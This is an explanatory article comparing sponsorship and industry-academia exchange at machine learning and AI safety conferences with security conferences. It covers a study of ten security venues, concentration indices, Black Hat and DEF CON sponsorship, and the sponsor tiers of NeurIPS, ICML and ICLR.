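# Industry sponsorship and industry-academia exchange at AI safety and machine learning conferences, compared with security conferences

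## What do sponsorship and exchange mean at a research conference?

A research conference is a meeting, usually annual, where researchers present and discuss new work. In most sciences, the papers that count toward a researcher's career are published later, in journals. In computer science, however, conferences publish the papers they accept, and a paper at a leading conference can count for as much as a journal article. Companies help pay for many of these conferences, and their employees attend them and write some of the papers. Some of the largest conferences are in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. A smaller set of events deals with AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

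Walter, Sauerwein and Woods (2026), in *Who Shares What?*, studied ten security and cyber insurance conferences. They found that few people spoke at both academic and industry events, and that sponsoring Black Hat, a large industry conference, had little visible connection to speaking there. To study how sponsorship relates to exchange at AI venues, researchers would first need to establish how each venue picks its speakers, and decide who counts as "industry" and what to measure.

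### Why computer science publishes at conferences

Conference papers make up 55 percent of computer science publications and journal articles 43 percent, according to *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022). Nearly every other field publishes more in journals, with engineering the exception. Even in computer science, journal articles receive 61 percent of citations and conference papers 37 percent.

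Computer scientists have long published at conferences, and industry contributed to the habit. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (Bouma-Sims, 2021) traces it to the field's early years, when the field was small and conferences kept people in touch. Company researchers cared less about citations than professors did and preferred to present at a national conference. As the field grew, conference proceedings had room for papers that journals could not fit, and by the late 1980s the proceedings circulated about as widely as journals. In 1999 the Computing Research Association, which represents the field in the United States, advised universities to give weight to conference papers in promotion decisions. The source is an undergraduate thesis that rests partly on eight interviews, so the detail about company researchers is only suggestive.

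*Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for the shift to conferences: meeting in person, fixed deadlines, and closeness to industry, since a company can review a year's main results in a few days. Kim's *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (2018) gives speed as another reason, since papers take a few months to go from submission to publication. *Viewpoint* (Halpern and Parkes, 2011) describes a growing debate over whether conferences should certify research as well as spread it.

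People from companies belong at academic computer science conferences. Some exchange between companies and universities would probably happen there even without sponsors, and any effect of sponsorship would be in addition to that.

### How a venue chooses its programme

The three main machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). They are big. The main track of NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.5 percent, as the organisers report in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525, or 27.4 percent. (The rate rises to 39 percent if one leaves out the papers that authors withdrew or organisers turned away without a decision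 on their merits.)

Papers get in through peer review. Under the NeurIPS main-track handbook (2026), authors submit without their names, anonymous reviewers write assessments, and the authors reply. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then considers all of this and decides together with a senior area chair. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program". The anonymity is partial, because authors may post a signed version online beforehand. Reviewers must not look for it, but they may well come across it.

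Under the handbook's rules on employers, the review system hides a paper from reviewers and chairs who have listed the same institution as one of its authors within the last three years. Even consulting one day a week counts as an affiliation. Researchers whose papers are accepted must declare outside support from the previous 36 months, including donated hardware and cloud computing, much of which would not appear on any sponsor list.

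To shape this part of the programme, a company would therefore need to work through the chairs and reviewers. At NeurIPS (2026), the board appointed a senior program chair, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard, who then chose the program chairs in discussion with the board. Two general chairs picked the rest of the organising team from an open call and recommendations, and the board reviewed their choices. Some organisers have both industry and academic affiliations. The NeurIPS home page lists one general chair under both Google DeepMind and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and a chair of the Atlanta site under both Georgia Tech and Google.

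A workshop is a one-day event held alongside the main conference for unfinished work, and its papers do not enter the proceedings. Researchers can present a paper at a workshop and then submit it to a main conference, so anyone who adds up papers across both may count the same work twice. Tapolcai and colleagues left workshop papers out of their count of leading conference papers because workshops vary so much.

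Outside teams propose the workshops. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026). At least two reviewers read each proposal, but the workshop chairs also balanced research areas, so good reviews did not guarantee acceptance. Each team proposes its own invited speakers, which gives a few organisers considerable influence over who speaks. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) sets some limits by barring organisers from giving talks at their own workshop and reviewers from judging proposals from their own organisation, which for a large corporation includes anyone in it worldwide.

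The same guidance encourages teams that bridge academia and industry, so a workshop may have speakers from both because of the selection criteria rather than a sponsor. NeurIPS does not pay travel costs for workshop organisers or speakers, and some past workshops have raised outside funds to bring speakers in. These donors might not appear on the main conference's sponsor list.

The organisers choose who gives invited talks at the main conference, without peer review of a paper. The 2026 conference had only 13 invited talks across its three sites, according to NeurIPS (2026). (Tutorials, which are longer teaching sessions, are chosen by competition, and 19 of 62 proposals were accepted.) A company with one invited speaker gets far more attention than a company with one poster among thousands, but both add one to a simple count of presenters.

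The organisers of an invitation-only meeting choose both the speakers and the audience. There may be no call for papers, acceptance rate or public list of attendees. Even if the meeting's whole purpose is exchange between companies and universities, outsiders may have no data to measure it.

Some conferences also sell speaking slots. Black Hat, for example, has held sessions called "Sponsored Workshops". Any test of whether sponsors get speaking slots needs to exclude such talks, because the sponsor openly bought the slot.

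### Industry, academia and everyone else

In AI safety at least six groups pay, organise or present:

- labs, meaning companies that develop frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind;
- other companies, from chipmakers to drug firms;
- universities;
- nonprofit safety groups, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities;
- government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute;
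- philanthropic funders, such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

It is better to count nonprofits, government institutes and funders as groups of their own, because they don't fit a split into industry and academia. For example, a paper might be written by one researcher at a lab and one at METR, a nonprofit. Counting METR as academia makes the paper look like exchange between a company and a university, though no university took part. Counting it as industry makes the paper look like exchange between companies, and leaving it out makes the paper look like the lab's work alone. Nonprofits do much of the work in this field, so how they are classified could decide the result.

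Sponsor data have the same problem. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) covers 19,124 cases of a company sponsoring a conference between 2000 and 2024. It excludes nonprofit sponsors, which is sensible for a study of corporations but could remove the main funder of an AI safety event. It also excludes pure exhibitors, companies that only rent a stand. NeurIPS now thanks its "exhibitors" for their support while it takes "sponsor applications", so anyone who extends Wang's data to 2026 will have to check what each organisation bought instead of relying on the label.

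Some invited speakers hold posts at both a company and a university. ICML (2026) announced six invited speakers. Susan Athey, Sham Kakade and Arvind Narayanan are listed with only university posts, and Aviv Regev is an executive at the drug company Genentech. Pascale Fung is both a co-founder of the company AMI Labs and a professor in Hong Kong, and Verena Rieser is a research scientist at Google DeepMind with an honorary chair at a Scottish university. Between one and three of the six come from companies, depending on how people with two posts are counted. NeurIPS's *2025 Invited Speaker Lineup Announced* (2025) similarly lists Kyunghyun Cho under both New York University and Genentech.

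### Measuring how concentrated sponsorship is

Suppose that five organisations sponsor a workshop and pay 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 thousand dollars, 100 thousand in all.

The Gini index measures how unequal the payments are. It is calculated by adding up the differences in payment between every pair of sponsors, then dividing by the number of sponsors times the total paid. Five sponsors make ten pairs, and here the differences are 30 (once), 40 (three times), 10 (three times) and 0 (three times), which add up to 180. Dividing by 5 × 100 gives 0.36. Five equal payments would give 0. If one sponsor paid everything, the index would be 0.8, and it would be closer to 1 with more sponsors on the list.

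The Herfindahl index instead measures how much of the total is concentrated in a few sponsors. It is the sum of the squares of each sponsor's share, which here is 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.32. Five equal sponsors would give 0.2, and a single sponsor would give 1. One divided by 0.32 is about 3, so this workshop is about as concentrated as one with three equal sponsors.

The Gini and Herfindahl indices can give conflicting results. Adding five small sponsors that pay 1 thousand each hardly changes the workshop's budget, but it raises the Gini index from 0.36 to 0.62 because the list now includes many tiny payers. The Herfindahl index falls slightly, from 0.32 to 0.29, because the biggest sponsor's share shrinks a little. Conversely, two sponsors that each pay half give a Gini index of 0, which means perfect equality, but a Herfindahl index of 0.5. The Herfindahl index is the better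 guide to whether a few companies control the funding.

Both require knowing how much each sponsor paid, and that data is scarce. Wang counts one link each time a company sponsors a conference, so the five original sponsors count equally and the Gini index is 0, even though one of them pays half the bill. Walter and colleagues had no price data either, and their Gini indexes measure how evenly talks are spread among speakers, not how evenly money is spread among sponsors.

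### Measuring exchange

If a paper has two authors at a university and one at a lab, full counting credits each institution with a whole paper, for a total of two. Fractional counting divides the credit by author, so the university gets two thirds and the lab gets one third. If the lab author also has a post at the same university, one can split that author's third in half, which leaves the university with five sixths and the lab with one sixth. Full counting favours institutions whose staff appear on many papers with long author lists. Fractional counting can give a lab very little credit for a paper that could not have been produced without its computers.

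Walter and colleagues count people in the same two ways. They credit each author or panellist with either 1 or 1/n for a talk, where n is the number of authors or panellists, and report results for both methods.

Either way, the three-author paper is mixed, meaning it has at least one company author and at least one university author. The share of mixed papers is the most direct sign of exchange in author lists. It excludes the paper by the lab and METR, which needs a separate count.

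Researchers measure cross-participation by matching names across venues. If Ada, Bo, Cai, Dina and Eli speak at an academic conference, and Eli and Fay speak at an industry one, only Eli speaks at both. Eli is 20 percent of the academic speakers but 50 percent of the industry speakers, so a cross-participation figure means little unless the reader knows which list it is a share of. In the security study, 5 percent of academic authors also presented at industry or insurance events.

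This measure does not show who a person works for. Eli may be a professor who gives talks to practitioners or an engineer who writes papers. At NeurIPS, company and university researchers submit to the same programme, so they can mix heavily without attending another type of venue.

### What it would take for AI venues to "track" security venues

The word "track" can carry three claims here, and each could be true while the other two are false.

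One hypothesis is that sponsorship is equally **concentrated** at AI and security venues, with a few sponsors holding a similar share of the total at each. Similar Gini and Herfindahl indexes, calculated from the same kind of data, would support this, and a clear difference in either direction would count against it. The sponsor lists also need to be of similar length, since both indexes depend on the number of sponsors. The academic security conferences averaged between 10 and 16 sponsors a year and Black Hat about 180, so a small safety workshop is a poor match for Black Hat. Without prices for the security conferences, the comparison has to use how often each sponsor appears, perhaps with its sponsor tier (the price level it bought) as a rough guide to money.

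The **separation** claim is that company and university people keep apart as much in AI safety and machine learning as they do in security. Cross-participation of a few percent, together with few papers that have both company and university authors, would support it. A large share of such papers would be strong evidence against it, even if hardly anyone from NeurIPS spoke at trade shows.

**Association** is the hardest to test. The claim is that venues with more lab sponsorship have more exchange, or that they have less. Testing it takes figures for several venues, or for one venue over many years. If the share of mixed papers rose with the labs' share of sponsorship, that would support the first version, and if it fell, the second. No pattern would count against both. Even a strong pattern could arise simply because large, prestigious venues attract sponsors and authors of every kind. The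 Black Hat result does not settle the question even for security, because it compares organisations within a single conference. A conference could favour none of its sponsors and still have more exchange, or less, than one with no sponsors.

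## What did the study of security conferences find?

Walter, Sauerwein and Woods first posted their study in 2024, under the title *InfoSec.pptx*. They collected 9,728 abstracts of papers and talks, and the names of 1,686 sponsors, from ten conferences between 2014 and 2022.

Four of the ten conferences are academic: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Like NeurIPS, they publish peer-reviewed papers. They are harder to get into, with acceptance rates of around 15 percent between 2005 and 2015, according to *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019).

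The other six are industry conferences. Black Hat, DEF CON, RSA and a Gartner conference cover information security. Advisen and NetDiligence cover cyber insurance, which pays out when a company suffers a breach or an attack.

Many sponsor lists were missing from the study's data, and although RSA began in 1991, its programme could be extracted only from 2017 onward. The academic conferences have also kept growing since 2022. *TopVenues* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) counts nearly 6,000 papers at the four conferences since 2019. Across all eleven venues in its collection, which include some survey journals, the yearly total rose from 820 in 2019 to 1,991 in 2025. A repeat of the study today would therefore start with a much longer list of academic authors.

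### Few people appeared at both kinds of venue

Five percent of academic authors also presented at an information security or insurance event. Seven percent of information security speakers and 4 percent of insurance speakers also appeared at another type of venue. The 7 percent includes people who appeared at insurance events, so the share who also published at an academic conference may be smaller.

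Academics moved freely between academic conferences. The 30 most frequent authors all had papers at IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and ACM CCS, though some had none at NDSS. Industry speakers were more likely to stick to one event. Only one of the 30 most frequent industry speakers spoke at Gartner, and he spoke nowhere else.

The 5 percent figure is easier to judge alongside how often academic authors appear at a second venue of any kind. *Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 13,000 papers from eleven academic security venues between 1980 and 2023. It found that 67 percent of authors had published at only one of the eleven, mostly because they had published only one paper. Many of them were probably doctoral students who later left research. About a third of authors therefore published at a second academic venue, and 5 percent looks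 less extreme next to a third than next to 100 percent. This rough comparison probably overstates the gap, since people have more chances to reappear over 44 years and eleven venues than over nine years and four venues.

The two lists also contain different sorts of people. For the academic list, Walter and colleagues counted every author of a paper, although usually only one or two present it. For the industry list, they counted the people on stage. A student who ran some of the experiments for an eight-author paper therefore counts as an "academic speaker" but is unlikely to be invited to RSA. The 5 percent might well have been higher if Walter and colleagues had counted only the people who presented papers.

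### How the authors matched names

Walter and colleagues treated each distinct name as one person. This can make the overlap look too small, because someone who publishes at NDSS as Emma Jones and speaks at Black Hat as Emma Q. Jones is counted as two people. It can also look too large if two different people share a name. Some speakers use pseudonyms, which hides further overlap. Walter and colleagues considered using affiliations to tell namesakes apart, but decided that researchers change jobs too often for this to work.

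Because so few people cross, even a modest number of errors matters. Demir and colleagues had the same problem with DBLP, a large computer science bibliography, where some entries merge the publications of several people who share a name. This affected 9 percent of the authors in their data, whom they excluded from their analysis of who works with whom. That is larger than the 5 percent reported in the security conference study, although that study used different data, so 9 percent is not its error rate. The true figure could be a few points higher or lower than 5 percent, but it could be 50 percent only if an enormous number of matches were missed.

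Organisations' names are also inconsistent. Sponsor lists include both Microsoft Corporation and Microsoft Research, Hewlett Packard also appears as HP, and Facebook became Meta partway through the period. The authors fixed the inconsistencies they noticed by hand, and say they probably missed some among less well-known companies.

### Venues are not employers

The study classifies authors by the type of conference where they publish, not by their employer. A Google engineer who publishes only at USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS therefore counts as an academic, and her papers with professors do not count as cross-participation. The 5 percent cross-participation figure is compatible with company researchers writing half of the papers at the academic conferences or none of them. This limits comparison with machine learning, because NeurIPS and ICML have no obvious counterpart to Black Hat.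 Finding many papers at NeurIPS with both company and university authors would not show that machine learning is more open than security, because the security figure measures how many authors publish at both types of conference.

The venues also don't divide neatly into academic and industry by content. Walter and colleagues compared the abstracts with two standard frameworks, one listing the tasks of defending an organisation and the other the techniques of attackers. Black Hat and DEF CON resembled the academic conferences in some respects. All of them gave patchy coverage to governance and to recovery after an incident, while RSA, Gartner and the insurance events covered such topics more consistently. Original research is common at Black Hat and DEF CON, and their abstracts are about as long as those at three of the four academic conferences. The people were largely different even where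 the kind of work was similar. (The topic results are the shakiest part of the study. The two methods of sorting abstracts agreed only moderately, and the authors call this disappointing.)

### A small group gave many of the talks

Most of the conferences scored between about 0.37 and 0.44 on the Gini index of talks per speaker, where 0 would mean that everyone gave the same number. For comparison, the authors cite Gini indexes for after-tax income of 0.375 in the United States and 0.42 in Mexico. Among the academic conferences, talks were spread most evenly at NDSS and least evenly at ACM CCS.

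Academic conferences were about as equal as industry ones under fractional counting, but considerably less equal under full counting. Walter and colleagues prefer to give the fractional figure some weight because nobody can contribute substantially to dozens of papers a year.

The most frequent industry speaker, Patrick Wardle, gave 33 talks, including more than ten each at Black Hat and DEF CON. The rest of the industry top 30 each gave between 10 and 15. In insurance, the most talks anyone gave was seven, and only 19 people gave more than three. The leading academic authors had more than fifty papers each but were rarely the sole author.

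These indices cover only people who got onto a programme at least once, so a conference that turned away every newcomer and shared its slots evenly among the same hundred regulars would score 0. EURECOM's *System Security Circus* (2022), a set of statistics on the four academic conferences, reports that only 4 percent of accepted papers in 2022 came from teams in which nobody had published at any of the four before. That could mean that newcomers struggle to get in, or that most of them write their first paper with a supervisor who has already published there.

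### Who sponsors which conferences

Academic conferences had far fewer sponsors than most of the industry ones, and different sponsors.

| Conference | Sponsors per year (average) | Main sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| The four academic conferences | 10 to 16 each | Large technology companies, US National Science Foundation |
| Black Hat | 179 or 197 | Security vendors |
| RSA | 75 | Security vendors |
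| NetDiligence | 57 | Insurers, law firms, forensics and data firms |
| Advisen | 18 | Insurers, law firms, forensics and data firms |
| Gartner | No complete data | No complete data |
| DEF CON | None | None |

The paper gives Black Hat's average number of sponsors as both 179 and 197, presumably because someone swapped two digits. Either figure is more than ten times the number at a typical academic conference.

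Large technology companies and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the academic research in the United States, supported all four academic conferences to a similar degree. Security vendors tended to sponsor one or two. A few nonprofits, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sponsored only USENIX Security. The technology companies usually bought higher tiers and the nonprofits lower ones, but the NSF was in the top tier most consistently. The study found no comparable agency outside the United States that regularly sponsored these conferences.

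A government agency tops the list of sponsors, so not all sponsorship money comes from industry. Walter and colleagues raise the concern that two of the five most common sponsors of academic conferences make money from behavioural advertising, which relies on tracking people, while these conferences publish research on privacy.

The study had no sponsorship prices, so it averaged each sponsor's tier, with 1 as the highest. This can hide large differences in how much sponsors paid. ACM CCS's *Call for Sponsorship* for 2026 lists Bronze at $3,000, Silver at $6,000, Gold at $10,000, Platinum at $20,000 and Diamond at $40,000 or more. Moving up from Bronze to Silver costs $3,000 and moving up from Platinum to Diamond costs at least $20,000, but an average of tiers counts each as one step. If price lists survive for the years in the study, researchers could use them to estimate how concentrated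 sponsorship money was at an academic security conference.

### Did Black Hat's sponsors get to speak?

Black Hat was the only industry security conference with sponsor lists going back far enough to compare sponsors with speakers. Over the whole period it had 592 sponsors, and its speakers came from 1,493 organisations. Only 219 organisations appear on both lists.

| | Had a speaker | Had no speaker | Total |
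|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored at least once | 219 | 373 | 592 |
| Never sponsored | 1,274 | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the 592 sponsors, 219 (37 percent) had a speaker. Those 219 made up 15 percent of the 1,493 organisations that speakers came from. Walter and colleagues conclude that sponsorship appears to have had little influence over who spoke.

According to the figures, sponsorship neither guaranteed an organisation a talk nor was required to get one. It could still have greatly improved an organisation's chances.

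The 85 percent is especially weak evidence because there were many more speaking organisations than sponsors. Suppose sponsoring Black Hat had guaranteed a talk, so that all 592 sponsors spoke alongside the same 1,274 non-sponsors. Non-sponsors would still have made up 68 percent of the speaking organisations.

A fair test would compare the 37 percent of sponsors that had a speaker with the percentage of non-sponsors that did, but nobody has counted the organisations that never sponsored but could have given a talk. If there were 10,000, the 1,274 that had a speaker would be 13 percent, and sponsors would be nearly three times as likely to speak. If there were 3,000, the figure would be 42 percent, and sponsors would be slightly less likely to speak than non-sponsors. The two percentages would be equal if there were about 3,440 such organisations.

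Both pools are defensible. A pool of 10,000 is probably too small if it covers every company, university and government office in the world with a security team, while 3,000 may be too large if it covers only organisations where someone has research worth presenting and wants to present it at Black Hat. The most useful pool would be the organisations that submitted a proposal, and Black Hat's reviewers would know which those were.

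Even the right pool would leave some problems:

- **Size.** Microsoft and Google stand out in the data, with 61 and 55 talks. Both employ many security researchers and would probably have given plenty of talks without sponsoring anything.
- **Timing.** The lists combine all the years, so a company that spoke in 2015 and first sponsored in 2021 is in the overlap, although its money came six years after its talk.
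- **Paid sessions.** Besides its sponsored workshops, Black Hat listed a "Sponsored Session" on its website for 2018, so some of the 219 may have bought their place openly.
- **Names.** Every company that the authors failed to match across the two lists makes the overlap look smaller than it was.

Sessions that companies bought inflate the measured overlap and missed matches reduce it, and it's hard to tell which error is bigger. The Black Hat figures are best read as a description of who was on both lists. To test whether sponsorship has any effect, researchers would need a different design, such as following the same companies before and after they start sponsoring.

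### DEF CON and the absence of sponsors

Walter and colleagues record DEF CON, a large hacker conference, as taking no sponsors, and cite it as a good example for other organisers. Its talks were spread among speakers more equally than those at most of the ten conferences, and they covered nearly every category of attack technique evenly.

In *Paid-for Vendor talk .... seems legit?*, a 2012 thread on the Dailydave security mailing list, DEF CON's founder wrote that the conference would not accept sponsorship "at any level" because he didn't want to risk "vendor taint". Another participant said that the smaller SOURCE Conference took sponsors but didn't sell them keynotes or ordinary talks, and that it clearly labelled vendor sessions.

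DEF CON shows that a large security conference can fill a varied programme without selling sponsorship. Whether refusing sponsors made the programme more varied or more equal is unclear, because DEF CON is the only such conference in the study, has no earlier period of sponsorship for comparison, and is unusual in other ways. It is explicitly for hackers, and 64 percent of its talks were about attacks, whereas talks about defence outnumbered those about attacks at every other conference. Refusing sponsors also doesn't keep companies away, since a vendor's employee can propose a talk like anyone else.

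DEF CON had some sponsors even then. Much of the event takes place in "villages", areas each devoted to one subject. Wall of Sheep's *Packet Hacking Village Sponsors* lists a platinum sponsor for DEF CON 30 in August 2022, within the period of the study, and later lists include T-Mobile and Deloitte. A researcher who looked only for a sponsor page on the main conference's website would miss these sponsors.

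DEF CON's sponsorship policy may have changed since then. For its 2025 training courses in Las Vegas, DEF CON offered sponsor packages from $5,000 to $20,000. The two most expensive included publicity at the main conference, such as a logo at the networking bar and a mention in the closing ceremonies. In *DEF CON 34 Calls for Content are OPEN!*, a post on the conference's own forum, sleestak invited sponsors, vendors and exhibitors to apply for the 2026 event. If the main conference now takes sponsors, researchers could compare its programme before and after the change, which would be better evidence than the study had.

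The study also found that conferences with more sponsors tended to have shorter abstracts, and suggests that their talks may be less complex. DEF CON and Black Hat don't fit this explanation well, because their abstracts were of similar length even though DEF CON had no sponsors and Black Hat had the most. More likely, the pattern arises because commercial conferences have shorter abstracts than research conferences, regardless of sponsorship.

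### Are security conferences a success story?

Walter and colleagues found little exchange between academia and industry at security conferences, but they still think the conferences should count as a success. They compare conferences with other ways of sharing security information. Researchers have found the quality of online advice and of threat intelligence feeds, which are streams of data about current attacks, disappointing. Software fixes circulate widely, and the difficulty is getting people to install them. Walter and colleagues consider conferences closer to software fixes than to advice or feeds, mainly because attendees, sponsors and research funders keep spending a lot of time and money on these events.

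This is decent evidence that people benefit from conferences, but the benefits may be jobs, customers or a line on a CV. It is weaker evidence that knowledge passes between companies and universities. The study could not observe that directly because it covers speakers, not audiences. For example, a bank's security engineer who learns something useful at USENIX Security without speaking there does not appear in the data. The paper suggests counting views of recorded talks, which would avoid tracking individual attendees.

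Practitioners can also read academic papers without attending the conferences. Barbieri and colleagues found that 29 percent of the papers published at the four academic conferences in 2024 and 2025 had already appeared online as preprints, typically five months before publication.

The study also questions whether more mixing would always help. People in one community share a vocabulary and assumptions, so a talk to insiders can skip the introduction. The study suggests interviewing organisers about what sponsors ask for, because lists of names don't show this.

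### Collaboration between companies and universities in security research

The conference study measures venues rather than employers. Several large studies of security papers come close to covering employers, but don't quite do so.

Demir and colleagues found a tightly connected field, in which 99.99 percent of the authors and their co-authors belong to a single network. That figure doesn't show how many of them work for companies. They had the affiliations of many authors but chose not to analyse the role of institutions, because EURECOM's statistics already covered it. They also left out money, because university departments rarely disclose their budgets and outsiders can't tell how institutions divide a joint grant. Their funding statement lists cloud computing credits from Google, a form of company support that would not appear on a conference's sponsor list.

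The EURECOM study comes closest to measuring collaboration between industry and academia at security conferences. Its 2022 edition covers 5,648 papers by 9,922 authors from 1,392 affiliations. Only a third of recently accepted papers came from a single institution, so about two thirds were joint work. But that figure doesn't separate collaborations between universities from those between companies and universities. A paper by ETH Zurich and Tsinghua University would count the same as one by Google and Stanford. Finding the share of papers that mix industry and academia would require sorting the 1,392 affiliations into companies, universities and others, which would take perhaps a few days. That share could then be compared directly with the one for machine learning.

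Sorting them would also show who dominates. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* found that about 600 institutions published at the four conferences between 2005 and 2015, and that the top 10 percent of them produced 77 percent of the papers. At least for that period, classifying about 60 institutions would have determined most of the result.

Team sizes are less useful as evidence of exchange between industry and academia. *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines* (2025) reports an average of 4.24 authors per paper at SOUPS, a conference on usable security, and 3.05 at Financial Cryptography, with both rising over time. Larger teams have more room for an author from another sector, but they may just include more students.

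The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University lists 392 cybersecurity articles with a Microsoft author between 2019 and 2024, and 371 with an IBM author. The State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity utility, had the most of any company, with 693, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences had 2,679. These are small shares of the roughly 260,000 articles published in the field over the period, though Microsoft's articles averaged 48 citations, about twice the average for American articles. The counts don't show who the companies' co-authors were.

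They probably also understate the amount of research that companies do. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* notes that firms such as Google and Microsoft may keep security work private for competitive or security reasons, or post it on their own websites. A company that finds a flaw in widely used software might describe it in a blog post or at Black Hat without writing a paper.

Some cooperation leaves even less of a record. *Research and Industry Partnerships in Cybersecurity and Privacy Research* (Benzel, 2021) describes three common forms: companies join with government funders such as the NSF, academics work at a company part-time or while on leave, and companies and universities make formal research agreements. The second form can make affiliations misleading. A professor who spends a year at Google might list the university, the company or both on a paper, and whether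 the paper counts as mixed depends on which she lists.

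## Who pays for the major machine learning conferences, and what do they get?

The big machine learning conferences have several times as many sponsors as the academic security conferences, and a different mix. Trading firms are more prominent than AI labs, and several of the leading labs don't appear on the sponsor lists. No government science agency appears on them either, whereas the National Science Foundation was among the steadiest sponsors of the security conferences.

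### Who is on the lists

ICLR lists 52 exhibitors and donors for its 2026 conference. None are in the Double Diamond tier, and twelve are in the Diamond tier. Seven of those twelve are trading firms (Citadel, D. E. Shaw, Eqvilent, G-Research, Jane Street, Jump Trading and Susquehanna), which use mathematical models to buy and sell shares and other assets. Three more (Encord, Prolific and Scale AI) sell data services or access to human evaluators to companies that build AI. The other two are Google and Microsoft.

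Some companies have announced their sponsorship levels for ICML 2026. Google and HPC-AI, which rents out computing power, were both Diamond sponsors (Google Research, *Google at ICML 2026*, 2026; HPC-AI, 2026). The cloud company Nebius bought a Silver package (Nebius, *ICML 2026*, 2026), after a Gold one the year before.

NeurIPS (2025) had the longest list, with 141 exhibitors. The table below sorts 133 of them, leaving out seven publishers and a financial group that sponsored the smaller site in Mexico City.

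| Type of exhibitor | Diamond | Platinum | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading and investment firms | 7 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Suppliers of data, chips or computing power | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 32 |
| Nonprofits, universities and research institutes | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Other companies | 11 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 10 | 73 |
| Total | 27 | 30 | 37 | 24 | 15 | 133 |

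The counts are approximate because some companies fit two rows. Amazon, for example, is under "other companies" but also sells computing power.

Trading and investment firms make up 16 percent of these exhibitors but 26 percent of the Diamond sponsors. Other Diamond sponsors include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance and General Motors, as well as the nonprofits Linux Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy. A study that excluded nonprofit sponsors would therefore miss some of the biggest payers, even at a mainstream conference.

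Financial firms have only recently become major sponsors. In 2019 those that sponsored ICML were small spenders, with JPMorgan at Gold and Credit Suisse at Bronze, according to eFinancialCareers, a jobs site. By 2024 Citadel, Jane Street and Jump Trading were in ICML's top tier. Financial firms also seem to commit early. A preliminary sponsor list for NeurIPS 2025 had Citadel, Jump Trading, Optiver and Susquehanna at Diamond before Amazon, Apple, Google or Microsoft had appeared there.

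### Where are the labs?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI do not appear on the sponsor lists for ICLR 2026 or ICML 2025. At NeurIPS 2025, OpenAI bought a Bronze package, the cheapest open to ordinary companies, and no entry matches Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Google is the exception among the leading labs, with a Diamond package at all three conferences.

MATS, a programme that trains new researchers in AI alignment and security, was in the Silver Pavilion at NeurIPS 2025, one tier above OpenAI. It also took a Silver package at ICLR 2026, from a range reserved for startups and academic institutions. A sponsor's tier is a poor guide to its size or how much research it does.

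It is unclear why the labs stay away. Google is presumably also well known enough to attract applicants without a booth, so fame alone may not explain their absence. Some of the labs' money may reach the conferences indirectly. At least nine of the ICLR 2026 exhibitors sell training data, human experts or evaluations, and several advertise frontier labs as customers. A lab that pays Scale AI or Handshake AI for data helps fund a company that buys a Diamond or Platinum package.

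Lab sponsorship barely varies across these three conferences. Google pays for the top tier, and the lists record no payment from most of the other labs. The exhibitor lists therefore can't show whether venues with more lab sponsorship have more exchange between companies and universities, or explain any difference in the number of joint papers.

### What a package buys

ICML (2026) sold seven packages.

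| Tier | Price | Space in the exhibition hall | Free registrations | May apply to the Expo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | $100,000 | 6 × 6 metre booth | 20 | Yes |
| Platinum | $80,000 | 3 × 6 metre booth | 16 | Yes |
| Gold | $45,000 | 3 × 3 metre booth | 8 | No |
| Silver | $30,000 | Display panel, television and table | 4 | No |
| Bronze | $20,000 | Table in a shared area | 2 | No |
| Ruby | $18,000 | None | 2 | No |
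| Book publisher | $1,000 | Table in a shared area | 0 | No |

Every exhibitor gets its logo on the website and an acknowledgement at the opening reception. All except publishers get access to a recruitment database, and Diamond sponsors can reserve an interview room. No package includes a paper or talk in the reviewed programme.

Much of this sponsorship is for hiring. On its exhibitor page, NeurIPS calls the conference "an extraordinary recruiting opportunity" and advises companies to arrange interviews early. Diamond and Platinum exhibitors and academic departments can each post up to six jobs free on its careers site. Other advertisements cost $100 each.

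Trading firms probably come mainly to recruit. They compete with labs for people with doctorates in machine learning, and eFinancialCareers describes a big conference presence as a cheap way to become known to potential recruits. Tower Research's *Tower Connects with the Global AI Community at ICML 2026* (2026) mentions meeting prospective applicants at the firm's booth. G-Research's *NeurIPS 2026* (2026) says the firm is sending both researchers and its "Talent team" to that conference, which opens in Sydney on December 6.

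A firm that comes to hire has little obvious reason to care which papers reviewers accept. Recruiting does bring company and university people together, but the exchange may consist mostly of job offers. If a doctoral student joins Jane Street after a chat at its booth, her knowledge moves from a university to a company, and she may publish much less afterwards. In author lists, this would appear only as a loss of academic papers, and it might not appear at all.

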